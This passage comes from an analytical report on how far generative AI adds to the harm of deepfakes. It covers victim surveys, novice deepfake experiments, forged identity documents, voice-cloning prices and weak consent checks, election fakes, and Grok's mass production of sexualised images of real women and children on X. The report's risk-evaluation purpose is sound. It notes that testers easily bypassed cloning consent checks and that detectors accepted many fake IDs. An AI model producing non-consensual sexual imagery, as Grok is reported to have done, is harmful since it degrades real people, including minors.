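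Respondents gave more mixed reasons than the paper's title suggests. The most common was lack of consent. Only "a few" respondents (the paper's term for fewer than a quarter) described the sexual video as violating their bodies. "Some" (25–45%) mentioned harms such as damage to their reputation when discussing the sexual videos or the videos that showed them saying something. One person accepted a partner's sexual video as long as nobody shared it. Many respondents were probably thinking about what would happen if the video got out, in which case someone might believe it.

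Other vignette studies also find that people disapprove more of fakes that are shared. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents found fakes for personal use less unacceptable than fakes for distribution, and they judged fakes of intimate partners more harshly than fakes of celebrities. According to Brigham and colleagues, two smaller studies in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2022), with 290 and 364 participants, had results in the same direction on both questions. But sharing a picture can hurt someone without deceiving anyone, so the extra disapproval doesn't show that the harm comes from people believing the picture is real.

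### Judging a picture that people know is generated

In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one full-frontal nude image of a person who didn't exist. The researchers told participants that the image was entirely AI-generated and asked them to imagine that someone had downloaded a photograph of the person clothed from social media, used an app to undress them and posted the result on the same platform.

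On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the harm to a female victim at an average of 4.17 for making the picture and 4.22 for sharing it. For a male victim, the ratings were 4.04 and 4.07. If harm depended mainly on an audience believing the picture, sharing it should have scored much higher than making it. But participants had read that the picture was online before answering either question, so they may not have distinguished making it from sharing it.

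Participants knew the picture was fake, but they didn't necessarily assume that people on the imaginary platform knew. A high rating could reflect the victim's humiliation, or the expectation that her colleagues would think the picture was real.

In a pretest for the experiment, people rated the realism of the six pictures on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 2.99 for an East Asian man to 3.72 for a Black woman. The pictures were far from flawless, yet people still expected considerable harm. Participants in the main experiment also rated realism, and the researchers checked that differences in realism, age and attractiveness didn't explain their findings about gender, race and country. They don't report an estimate of how much realism itself affected the harm ratings, although their data could provide one.

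American participants thought that making the picture harmed the Black woman less than the other two women, even though hers was the most realistic in the pretest. Eaton and colleagues attribute this to racist stereotypes, which is more plausible than people finding realistic pictures less harmful. A simple comparison of the six pictures would therefore be misleading about how realism affects perceived harm.

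Experiments like these can establish that a detail in a description changes how outsiders judge the act, but those judgements may be a poor guide to how much a victim suffers. Tonei and Vecchi (2026), in *Context and the Perception of Harm*, described the same sexual harassment to different people as happening either online or in person. People judged the online version about 7% less serious on average, mostly because of the cases that involved images. They may have been applying a general belief that things online matter less, and they could make a similar mistake about crude fakes.

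### What young people and victims report

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. Thorn reports that they attributed the harm largely to emotional effects, possible damage to reputation, and increasingly photorealistic pictures that viewers believe are real.

An announcement of the results, Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, gives figures for these reasons: 30% cited emotional distress, 29% reputational damage and 26% deception. It also reports that 16% saw no harm or thought it depended on the context. Among those who saw no harm, 28% explained that the images aren't real, which would be fewer than 5% of everyone in the survey. (The announcement gives 41% as the share who see harm, which is hard to reconcile with the 16%. The 84% in the main report fits much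 better.)

Young people therefore rarely think that a nude is harmless because it's fake. But the survey was about deepfake nudes in general, and a reason such as "reputational damage" could apply whether or not anyone believes the picture is real. The survey can't show how the answers would change if everyone at school knew that the picture was fake.

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that people blamed, judged and socially punished women even when they knew the content was fake. Yet the women's main fear was how quickly a deepfake could spread and be treated as credible evidence, a harm that does depend on deception. The first finding fits Döring and Le's (2026) argument that a fabricated sexual image triggers existing habits of shaming women for their sexuality. If so, the image can harm a woman's reputation even if no one believes it is real.

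Victims can report harms that people responding to vignettes can only imagine, but they are hard to sample. Döring and Le cite a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of people said they had been victims of AI-generated intimate imagery. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain about 22 victims, too few to compare different kinds of fake. Researchers can find more by advertising for volunteers or by reading online forums, as Le and Döring did with 134 Reddit posts by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. But victims who volunteer or post may have suffered more than those who were little affected, or less than those who find the experience too painful to discuss.

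A self-selected sample can still show that a kind of harm exists. One credible account from a woman who was afraid to go to work, even though her friends all knew the picture was fake, would prove that people don't have to believe a picture is real for it to cause harm. It wouldn't show how common such cases are, or whether a more realistic picture would have hurt her more. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) note in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, a study of victims' experiences, that limited research has examined whether sexual deepfakes cause distinct harms.

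### Violation or belief

The disagreement is easier to follow if the average harm from one picture, h in the earlier formula, has two parts:

h = w + q × b

Here w is the harm the picture does even if it deceives nobody, q is the chance that somebody who matters to the victim believes it, and b is the extra harm if they do.

People who see the violation itself as the harm think that w is large and depends little on realism. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates harms that require distribution from an infringement of sexual privacy that occurs as soon as somebody generates the picture. It draws on the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, who describe this as exploiting a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification. Dana Mahr, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, regards sexual deepfakes as "technologies of power" that coerce women, and objects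 to treating them simply as deceptive media. On this view, a label does little for the victim, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also cautions that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

Others argue that realism adds a good deal through q. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* (2023), a student's article in a law journal, finds the possible effects of deepfakes especially alarming because deepfakes look so real, and mentions consequences for the victim's employment as well as emotional distress. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* argues that lifelike fakes are more powerful tools for blackmail than earlier photo manipulation. That comparison ignores skilled Photoshop work, but a blackmailer's threat is much weaker if anyone can see that the victim's head has been pasted on.

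Realism also matters because it can leave lasting doubt about whether a picture is fake. Classmates may know today that it is, but somebody can crop out a label that says so, and a future employer may find the picture without knowing. Viewers can see for themselves that a crude composite is fake, but the victim of a lifelike one may have to keep explaining, and she can't be sure that people believe her.

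Realism may matter even when no one is deceived. *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, an article republished by Creatives Unite, compares seeing oneself digitally undressed to looking down from a tall building, which can terrify a person who knows she is safe. Philosophers call such feelings recalcitrant emotions, because they persist despite what the person believes. Since the picture looks like the victim's own body, she may feel as humiliated as if it were genuine. Realism would then raise w in the formula.

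de Ruiter (2021), a philosopher, also combines realism with violation. She argues that the distinctive wrong of a deepfake is to portray people in ways in which they would be unwilling to be portrayed, but the right she defends is protection against manipulating "hyper-realistic" representations of a person's image and voice. This is close to the EU's approach, which requires a lifelike body without requiring that anyone be fooled.

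Realism may also lead to more fakes. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes interviews in which many participants said a key motivation was praise from peers for making realistic fakes. If crude fakes earn less praise, a model that makes more realistic ones could raise N, the number of attempts, even if crude fakes would harm each victim just as much.

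I find the case for a large w convincing, mainly because Kugler and Pace's label made no difference to pornography and a clear difference to everything else. The case that realism adds nothing is much weaker, because none of these surveys tested the effect of realism.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to vary the realism of a sexual fake while keeping everything else the same. Döring and Le's overview mentions experiments that varied the victim's gender, age or celebrity status. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, a study of 321 people, compared victims whose faces appeared in a fake with victims whose bodies did. Nobody seems to have compared a photorealistic nude with a drawing or a visibly pasted composite, or a fake nude with a fake picture in underwear or a swimsuit.

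Such an experiment could use three versions of one story about a schoolgirl, told in words so that nobody has to make the picture. In the first, a classmate pastes her face onto a nude body so badly that everyone can see the join. In the second, the picture is lifelike but everyone knows that it is fake. In the third, it is equally lifelike and some pupils believe it. The positions predict different results:

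| Change in the story | If violation matters most | If belief adds harm | If a lifelike look adds harm by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted to lifelike, everyone knows | Little change | Little change | More harm |
| Lifelike, everyone knows, to some believe it | Little change | More harm | Little change |

More than one of these could be true, in which case ratings would rise at both steps. If harm ratings vary between people about as much as they did in Eaton and colleagues' experiment, 250 participants per version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If there were no real difference, the same number would give a similar chance of showing that any difference is smaller than 0.2 points. Ratings may bunch near the top of the scale, so researchers should also ask people which version they would least like to happen to them.

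Two further versions of the survey question, with the girl in underwear and in a swimsuit, would show how much the perceived harm depends on nudity. Brigham and colleagues found a very large gap between responses to depictions of a sexual act and of a sport. A model that refuses to make nudes but readily puts a classmate in lingerie produces images that fall somewhere between the two.

These would still be outsiders' predictions. To learn about actual harm, a support service could ask everyone who contacts it how realistic the picture was, whether anyone believed it and how they have been coping. The effect of realism would be hard to separate from the effect of wider spread, because someone who takes the trouble to make a convincing fake may also work harder to spread it.

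## Studies of the skill, time and money a fake takes

If a crude fake of a classmate hurts her nearly as much as a lifelike one, most of the harm from an image model comes from making such pictures quick and easy to produce. Few studies measure how much work a fake takes, and most of those measure it only for fakes made with a model, without a comparison to making one by hand.

### Two hours to fake a colleague

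In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues asked university students to make a video in which Kevin, a member of the research team, appeared to say a set sentence. The students received about three hours of footage of Kevin facing the camera and a recording of someone else saying the sentence, and had two hours to finish. Some had taken only introductory computing, while others had studied machine learning or visual effects. Only three had tried to make a deepfake before.

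In one session, 39 students tried to make a deepfake with any software they could find. Nine (23.1%) produced one with both picture and sound, ten produced only one of the two, and 20 produced neither. The researchers later invited the same students back, gave them two deepfake tools with tutorials, and allowed another two hours. Of the 29 who took part, 17 (58.6%) finished a deepfake.

Some of this rise probably came from knowing which tools to use, but the students had also practiced, and those who didn't come back may have been the ones who had struggled. Dropouts can't explain the whole rise, because 17 of 39 students (44%) would still have finished if all ten dropouts had come back and failed. Practice is harder to rule out because nobody did the sessions in the opposite order.

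Mehta and colleagues name finding the right tool as the main obstacle, followed by getting it to work, but the students' requests for help in the free-choice session suggest the reverse order. Half of the 28 requests were about debugging software, and one in seven was about finding a tool. An app or website that runs the software for its users removes both problems.

The researchers counted a deepfake as finished if the student had made the picture and sound and joined them, whether or not the result was convincing. Five examiners, who knew that the videos might be fake, rejected every one. In the free-choice session, about a third of the voices sounded vaguely like Kevin and none sounded similar to him. The assigned tools produced realistic pictures, but the voices were still only vaguely like his. The novice success share is therefore 23% or 59% if the harm criterion is a finished deepfake,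 and zero if a suspicious viewer has to believe it. (With 39 people, a result of zero is compatible with a true share of up to about 9%.)

One student with a media background altered the lip movements in an ordinary video editor. The algorithm that Mehta and colleagues call the best of the detection program's four scored this video 7 out of 100, where 100 means fake. Other videos that passed as genuine scored 48 and 49. This is only one video, and the researchers note that such editing takes a very long time to do well. Still, it shows a risk in using deepfake detectors to decide which fakes pass, because a detector built to recognise generated video may miss handmade changes. That would make ordinary tools look better than they do to a human viewer.

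These success rates are for software that is now more than three years old, so they aren't reliable estimates of what a novice can do today.

### Identity documents that look right

A forged identity card can look right to nearly everyone and still fail a specialist's check. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested image models including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana on tasks a forger might want done. The models had to create a card from a description, place a blank card in a realistic photograph, replace a portrait and add lines of text.

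The models could reproduce the general layout and colours, but they smoothed away fine security patterns and gave portraits a regular digital grain instead of the texture of engraving or ink. They also damaged parts of the card they were supposed to leave unchanged. Several put bears on Californian driving licences, presumably because the state flag has one.

Vinogradov concludes that the models are a limited threat where checks cover a document's material and texture. Their output looks realistic but doesn't meet the harm criterion, at least when a document examiner checks it. The evidence is one expert's reading of selected examples, with no pass rates. Vinogradov also points out that blur, compression and bad lighting hide the details an examiner needs, and that some verification services seem to rely mostly on general appearance. A landlord who receives a photograph of a licence by email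 can't feel the card or tilt it to see the hologram.

Later tests show some improvement. *IDSPACE* (2026), a paper on software that generates test documents, includes a small comparison of two OpenAI models asked to copy a sample card and replace its personal details with fictional ones. GPT-Image-1 changed all the details and was clearly better than GPT-4o, but both got the size and style of the lettering wrong.

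How well a model can forge a document also depends heavily on the script. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reports 200 attempts to fill in text fields on identity cards using generative models. The models produced correct characters in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese ones and 6% of the Bengali ones. A developer who tested only Bengali cards would therefore underestimate how useful its model is for forging English-language ones.

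Das and colleagues also measured how often fake cards get past software. They made 140 cards with the help of generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They gave these pictures and 136 pictures of genuine documents to nine publicly available models, including specialised detectors and general AI models such as GPT-5. At their default settings, the nine models accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes.

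A detector can accept few fakes simply because it rejects many documents of both kinds. One detector accepted only 25% of the fakes but also rejected 62% of the genuine documents. GPT-5 accepted 37% of the fakes and rejected 6% of the genuine documents, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. When the researchers set the models to accept only 1% of the fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents. A bank could hardly turn away that many honest customers, though banks may use better software than these public models. The test included no forgeries made entirely by hand, so it estimates p but not uplift.

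AI or Not, a company that detects AI-generated material, found a much higher pass rate when it tested 16 image models. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports that 92% of 75 attempts produced documents that looked authentic to human reviewers. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results. The article mentions no attempt to get the documents past a real identity check and doesn't describe the reviewers' training. Vinogradov argues that most people have never studied security features closely, so they easily mistake a plausible picture for an authentic document.

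These results are compatible, because a model's cards may satisfy most people at a glance, get past detection software about a third of the time and still fail under an examiner's magnifying glass. The newer models are better at following instructions and writing text, but none of these tests shows that they can reproduce the physical details Vinogradov looked for. A capability threshold for forged documents therefore has to specify who checks them and whether the checker sees the card or only a picture of it.

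The baseline for ordinary tools is also lower than the effort of manual editing, because a forger can buy a fake instead of making it. Vinogradov examined samples from two underground services and thinks that both mainly insert new details into ready-made templates. Files from one of them contained traces of standard image-editing software. Das and colleagues describe the other, OnlyFake, as a seller of AI-generated documents at about $15 each. Vinogradov finds it unclear how much of the work a generative model did, but this makes no difference to what the buyer pays. For someone willing to use such a service, an image model replaces only a small purchase, so it saves much less effort than a comparison with manual editing would suggest. It may add more for someone who already has an image generator on their phone but would never visit a criminal website.

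### Image models tuned to real people

Someone who wants many pictures of one woman can train an image model further on photographs of her. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly available models of this kind. One large hosting site had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which produced photorealistic pictures of a real person. Users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Across two popular model families on two sites, 96% of the 2,083 models of real people depicted women.

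According to model descriptions and online tutorials, training takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from people promoting the method and did not time anyone. The 15 minutes probably exclude collecting the photographs, installing the software and starting again after a mistake. Mehta and colleagues' students lost a lot of time to such problems.

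Most users don't have to train a model, because someone else already has. Each model has been downloaded about 430 times on average, so 15 minutes of training comes to roughly two seconds per download. The skill is also concentrated, since only 2,804 accounts uploaded all the "Celebrity" models and one of them uploaded 975. An evaluator who timed novices training a model from scratch would greatly overestimate the effort behind a typical fake of a film star.

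That saving mostly disappears when the target is a private person, because nobody is likely to have shared a model of her, though the tag did cover some barely famous people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Image-editing models also reduce the effort, since they can start from a single photograph and need no training. For fakes of classmates, the ability to edit an uploaded photograph probably matters more than the number of tuned models online.

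Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open model called Flux. By December, 44% of the tuned Flux models that users added to the site depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues think that cheap, efficient tuning was the main cause of the growth. But they also write that Flux made better pictures than earlier open models, which may have been why people wanted it. Because tuning became easier and picture quality improved at the same time, we can't tell from upload counts how much each contributed.

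The counts also don't measure how many fakes people made, because someone can download a model and never use it, or use it to make a thousand pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they have no pass rate. They didn't compare the tuned models with Photoshop.

### The price of a voice

Two of the 2026 voice services accept very short recordings. ElevenLabs requires at least ten seconds, and Speechify accepts 5 to 60 seconds, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks American regulators to act against the company. A convincing clone may need a longer recording. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of speech per person for the clones that their listeners could barely distinguish from human voices. To show how the requirement has changed, researchers would have to find the shortest recording that meets the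 same harm criterion each year, and nobody seems to have published such a series.

Prices were already low in 2025, when the American organisation Consumer Reports assessed six cloning services. According to NBC Miami, a clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four, which included Speechify. The later *Draft Complaint* gives a higher price for Speechify, whose cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month. It also alleges that customers have to pay for a whole year, which would be $228. The two groups may have tested different Speechify products, and the complaint is an advocacy group's case against the company. Whatever these services charge, a scammer can download a free cloner such as the one by Clark and colleagues.

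Imitating a relative's voice without cloning is also free. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports that scammers used to attempt a rough imitation of a young relative's voice. This requires no software or recording. To use a clone, a scammer has to find a recording of the right person and connect that person to the victim's telephone number. Cloning may therefore take more effort per call than the method it replaces.

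Suppose a scammer who sobs "Grandma, it's me" can call 20 strangers an hour, but only two if he has to prepare a voice clone for each call. The cloned calls would have to succeed ten times as often to deceive as many people per hour. They might well do so, but the gain would then come entirely from the higher success rate, and the low price of cloning would be a minor advantage. The calculation changes when one voice works on many victims. A single clone of a politician can be used for thousands of automated calls, though a human mimic could also record that message once.

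There seems to be no published figure for what the same fake would cost with a splice or a hired mimic. For written scams, Brookman cites a study in which generative AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents, a 38-fold reduction. Prices for voice fakes made with and without generative AI would give a similar effort ratio in money, as long as both methods had to meet the same harm criterion.

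### Consent checks as part of the effort

If a voice cloning service asks for proof of the speaker's consent, an estimate of what a fake takes should include the time and effort needed to get past that check. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Those four only required customers to tick a box confirming that they had permission. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers easily got around this requirement. Only Descript, which required a specific spoken statement of consent, had a safeguard that NBC Miami describes as somewhat effective.

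Huo (2024), in *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards*, had already described a report that safeguards on popular cloning tools failed to stop users from impersonating political leaders. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) lists unique audio consent statements among the measures Consumer Reports recommended. The *Draft Complaint* alleges that in 2026 Speechify's checks still did not reliably stop people from cloning someone else's voice.

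A consent checkbox adds almost no effort, although it might make a prankster reconsider. A check that works adds more, but no more than the effort of using the easiest alternative without one. A criminal gang with a technically minded member can switch to a downloaded voice-cloning tool and lose perhaps an afternoon, while a teenager who wanted to imitate a teacher may give up. Good consent checks should therefore reduce the share of novices who succeed much more than they reduce what experts can do.

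For this reason, evaluators should measure effort both with the checks in place and without them.

### Which measures the studies supply

Most of these studies provide part of one or two of the five measures of uplift, but Vinogradov's provides none. No study in the table compares a model with ordinary tools on the same task.

| Study | Closest measure | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
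| Mehta and colleagues | Novice success share | 23% and 59% finished a deepfake; none convinced the examiners | A group limited to ordinary tools |
| Vinogradov | None, only an expert's description | Plausible layout, poor security features | Pass rates, times and handmade forgeries |
| Das and colleagues | Pass rate with a model | Software accepted 24–37% of fake cards | Pass rate for handmade cards |
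| Biometric Update | Pass rate with a model | 92% of attempts looked authentic to reviewers | Handmade cards and a real identity check |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Effort with a model | A claimed 15 minutes and 20 photographs | Timed trials, pass rates and effort by hand |
| Consumer Reports | Effort with a model, including consent checks | Free to $5 per clone, with weak checks at most services | Listeners' judgements and the cost of a mimic |

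Only Mehta and colleagues' data on students allow a rough calculation of passing outputs per hour. If every student used the full two hours, the group spent 8.7 hours per finished deepfake when they chose their own tools and 3.4 hours with assigned tools. If passing means convincing the examiners, the rate is zero in both sessions. None of the studies measured the difference in the victim's outcome.

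No published randomised trial appears to have given some people a generative model and others ordinary editing tools, and compared the fakes they made. The experiment on image makers outlined earlier could fill this gap if researchers added two tasks: imitating a volunteer's voice for a phone call and changing one price on a mock receipt. The volunteer's relatives would judge the voices, and accounts clerks would judge the receipts. Researchers would leave any consent checks on and log the time and cost of each attempt. The results would show whether a model mainly raises the share of fake voices that fool the judges and, for crude pictures, the number of attempts people make.

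## Records of misuse

Nobody seems to have run that trial, but people who want to deceive or humiliate someone have had both image generators and ordinary editing tools for several years. Which tools they choose is some evidence of how much the generators help. The records of those choices come from fact-checkers, journalists, campaigners and regulators, who each see only some of the fakes.

### What fact-checkers find

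In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 trained raters classify the false claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks, most of them from 2016 to November 2023. In recent years, about 80% of the claims relied on a picture, video or recording. The raters sorted the pictures by what made them misleading: a false claim about what the picture shows, a false statement written as text in an image, or a change to the picture itself, including generating it with AI.

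Pictures with a false context were the most common kind throughout the study and still made up a majority at its end. Text images came next, followed by altered or generated pictures, an order that matches how easy each kind is to make. Most of the pictures with a false context had the false caption written on them, so people could share it without retyping it.

AI-generated pictures were a tiny share of the altered pictures until early 2023. By November they were nearly as common as pictures with ordinary Photoshop-style changes. Some of this rise may reflect what fact-checkers found interesting. After a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral in March 2023, the average number of fact checks per AI picture rose sharply, then fell back to about the level for other altered pictures. Dufour and colleagues counted each picture once, so repeated checks didn't inflate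 the AI share directly. But that interest could also have led fact-checkers to pick AI pictures they would otherwise have ignored.

The AI share may also be too low. Raters recorded a picture as AI-generated only if the fact check identified it as such, and some pictures that looked generated had no such note. A recaptioned photograph is also easier to expose than a picture generated from text, which has no original for a reverse image search to find. If fact-checkers caught half of the recaptioned photographs but only a fifth of the generated pictures, a recorded ratio of seven recaptioned photographs to one generated picture would mean a true ratio of 2.8 to one.

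Dufour and colleagues take the steady popularity of false captions as a sign that they work. They probably do, but a caption takes a few seconds to write, so people might use many of them even if each one fooled fewer viewers than a good generated picture would. In the earlier formula, a large number of attempts (N) can make up for a low pass rate (p). By the end of the study period, videos featured in more than 60% of the claims that used media, but the study classified only still pictures in this detail, so it can't show how many of those videos were deepfakes.

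### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked what political fakes would have cost without AI. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed.

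For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of getting similar material from a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. When Donald Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, some were AI-generated, but anyone could have added an endorsement to an existing picture of Swift in Photoshop. His campaign could also have handed out free T-shirts at a rally and photographed the people wearing them. Two of the pictures he shared were real photographs of a supporter in a "Swifties for Trump" shirt.

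These estimates are the paper's own, and each covers a single fake. A presidential campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but a thousand different fakes at $200 each would cost $200,000. The estimates support the claim that these particular fakes didn't depend on AI, but they are weaker evidence about a person with no budget or a campaign that wants a separate fake for every town.

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts comparing cheap fakes with AI-generated material. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated material in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes.

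Their explanation is that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't demand good evidence, so extra fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because a hidden, hostile fake could bring them legal trouble or damage their reputation. It contrasts this with explanations based on the quality, cost and distribution of deepfakes, such as Kapoor and Narayanan's.

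If professional campaigners hold back because they fear being caught, a model with more realistic output might change their behaviour very little. It would have more effect on people who make fakes anonymously, since they have no reputation to lose.

Both sets of counts predate the image models of 2025 and 2026, so today's proportions may be quite different. Wu and colleagues list more recent incidents without counting them. In July 2026, Google launched an experimental image generator in Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after the spread of misleading reconstructions that appeared to come from a mapping service. Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post carried an "AI-generated" label. The case doesn't show how many viewers overlooked the label.

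Wu and colleagues also argue that realism alone doesn't explain the risk, because even a visibly flawed picture can lead to a serious mistake if it seems to come from someone with authority.

### Misuse that reaches the news

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They recorded what the misusers did and the kinds of generated material involved. The table gives four of their categories, and one case can appear in it more than once.

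| What the misuser did | Images | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted as a real person, such as a politician or colleague | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Fabricated evidence, documents or events | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Made intimate imagery of an adult without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Otherwise used or altered a person's likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Impersonators mainly used audio and video, while people who fabricated evidence mainly used images and text. Across all types of misuse, most people used easily available tools that required little technical skill. Marchal and colleagues point out that impersonation scams, forgery and fake personas existed before generative AI, but they think the technology has changed the cost of these methods and who can use them. If so, the share of novices who succeed would be a useful measure, but their cases don't compare these misusers with people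 who used other tools.

The proportions also depend on what journalists find interesting. Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27% of the total, while harassment accounted for about 6%. A fake of a president gets wide coverage, but a fake nude of a schoolgirl usually doesn't, and her family may not want it to. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that cases with less noticeable harm may get less coverage. A few weeks of activity on one social network in the winter of 2025–26 showed how much a collection of news stories can miss.

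### Grok

In late December 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, gained new picture-editing features. Users of Musk's social network, X, could ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. People knew about the feature, it was free, and they could see others using it.

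Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The team concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

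The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

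With a random sample that large, sampling error could shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on 101 images, which the CCDH scaled up to about 23,000. Its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexual image affects the estimate more than sampling error does. The CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so a picture of somebody in an ordinary bikini counts. The CCDH also included men and children, whereas the Times counted only women, which explains part of the gap between 65% and 41%. As Conger and colleagues describe them, neither method tested whether the person in the picture existed or had agreed to it. The 3 million is an estimate of all sexualised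 images, and the number that were non-consensual must be lower, though probably still very large.

Other estimates vary even more. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, TechSpot reports. Copyleaks, which sells AI detection, identified about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the first day of the surge, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. Copyleaks counted only the images it observed and called its figure conservative.

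### What Grok added

Grok's account posted the pictures, so people who saw them there had good reason to know that they were fake. Someone could post one elsewhere without that context, but the harm had often already begun. One woman told Grok to delete a sexualised image of her and added, "I didn't give you my permission". Indicator reports that Grok also edited a photograph of a Holocaust survivor to show her in a swastika bikini. That picture seems harmful even though probably nobody would believe she had worn it.

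Grok's edits are strong evidence that a fake can degrade someone without deceiving viewers, but because they looked realistic, they don't show that a crude fake would have been as degrading. *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) quotes Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat, who thinks that speed and ease set such tools apart from older photo montages. But Koltai is talking about the ease of making realistic content, so her explanation doesn't separate ease from realism either.

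If a person needed an hour to make such a picture in Photoshop, the 1.8 million pictures in the lower estimate would have required 25,000 people working eight hours a day for all nine days. Nobody would have organised that, so nearly all of these pictures exist because making one took only a typed sentence. The hour is a guess, but even at ten minutes a picture, the work would have required more than 4,000 people.

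Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals don't measure the same harm, because a video usually takes more work than an edited photograph and the forum's videos were probably more explicit than most of Grok's bikini images. The victims also differed. Many of the people in Grok's images were influencers, musicians or actresses, but others seemed to be ordinary users of X.

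In the political counts, by contrast, most fakers use simple methods, probably because a false caption takes seconds to write. There is no similarly quick way to fake a nude image of a particular woman.

### How X and the regulators responded

X first limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). The number of images fell considerably, even though the limit didn't reduce the model's ability to edit images. But The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images, including to undress people.

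*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X tightened its restrictions further on 14 January. No user anywhere, paying or not, could have Grok's X account alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Afterwards, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

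The new restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, reported that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. An evaluator who tested only Grok's public account after 14 January would have missed the sexual content that people could still make on the app and website.

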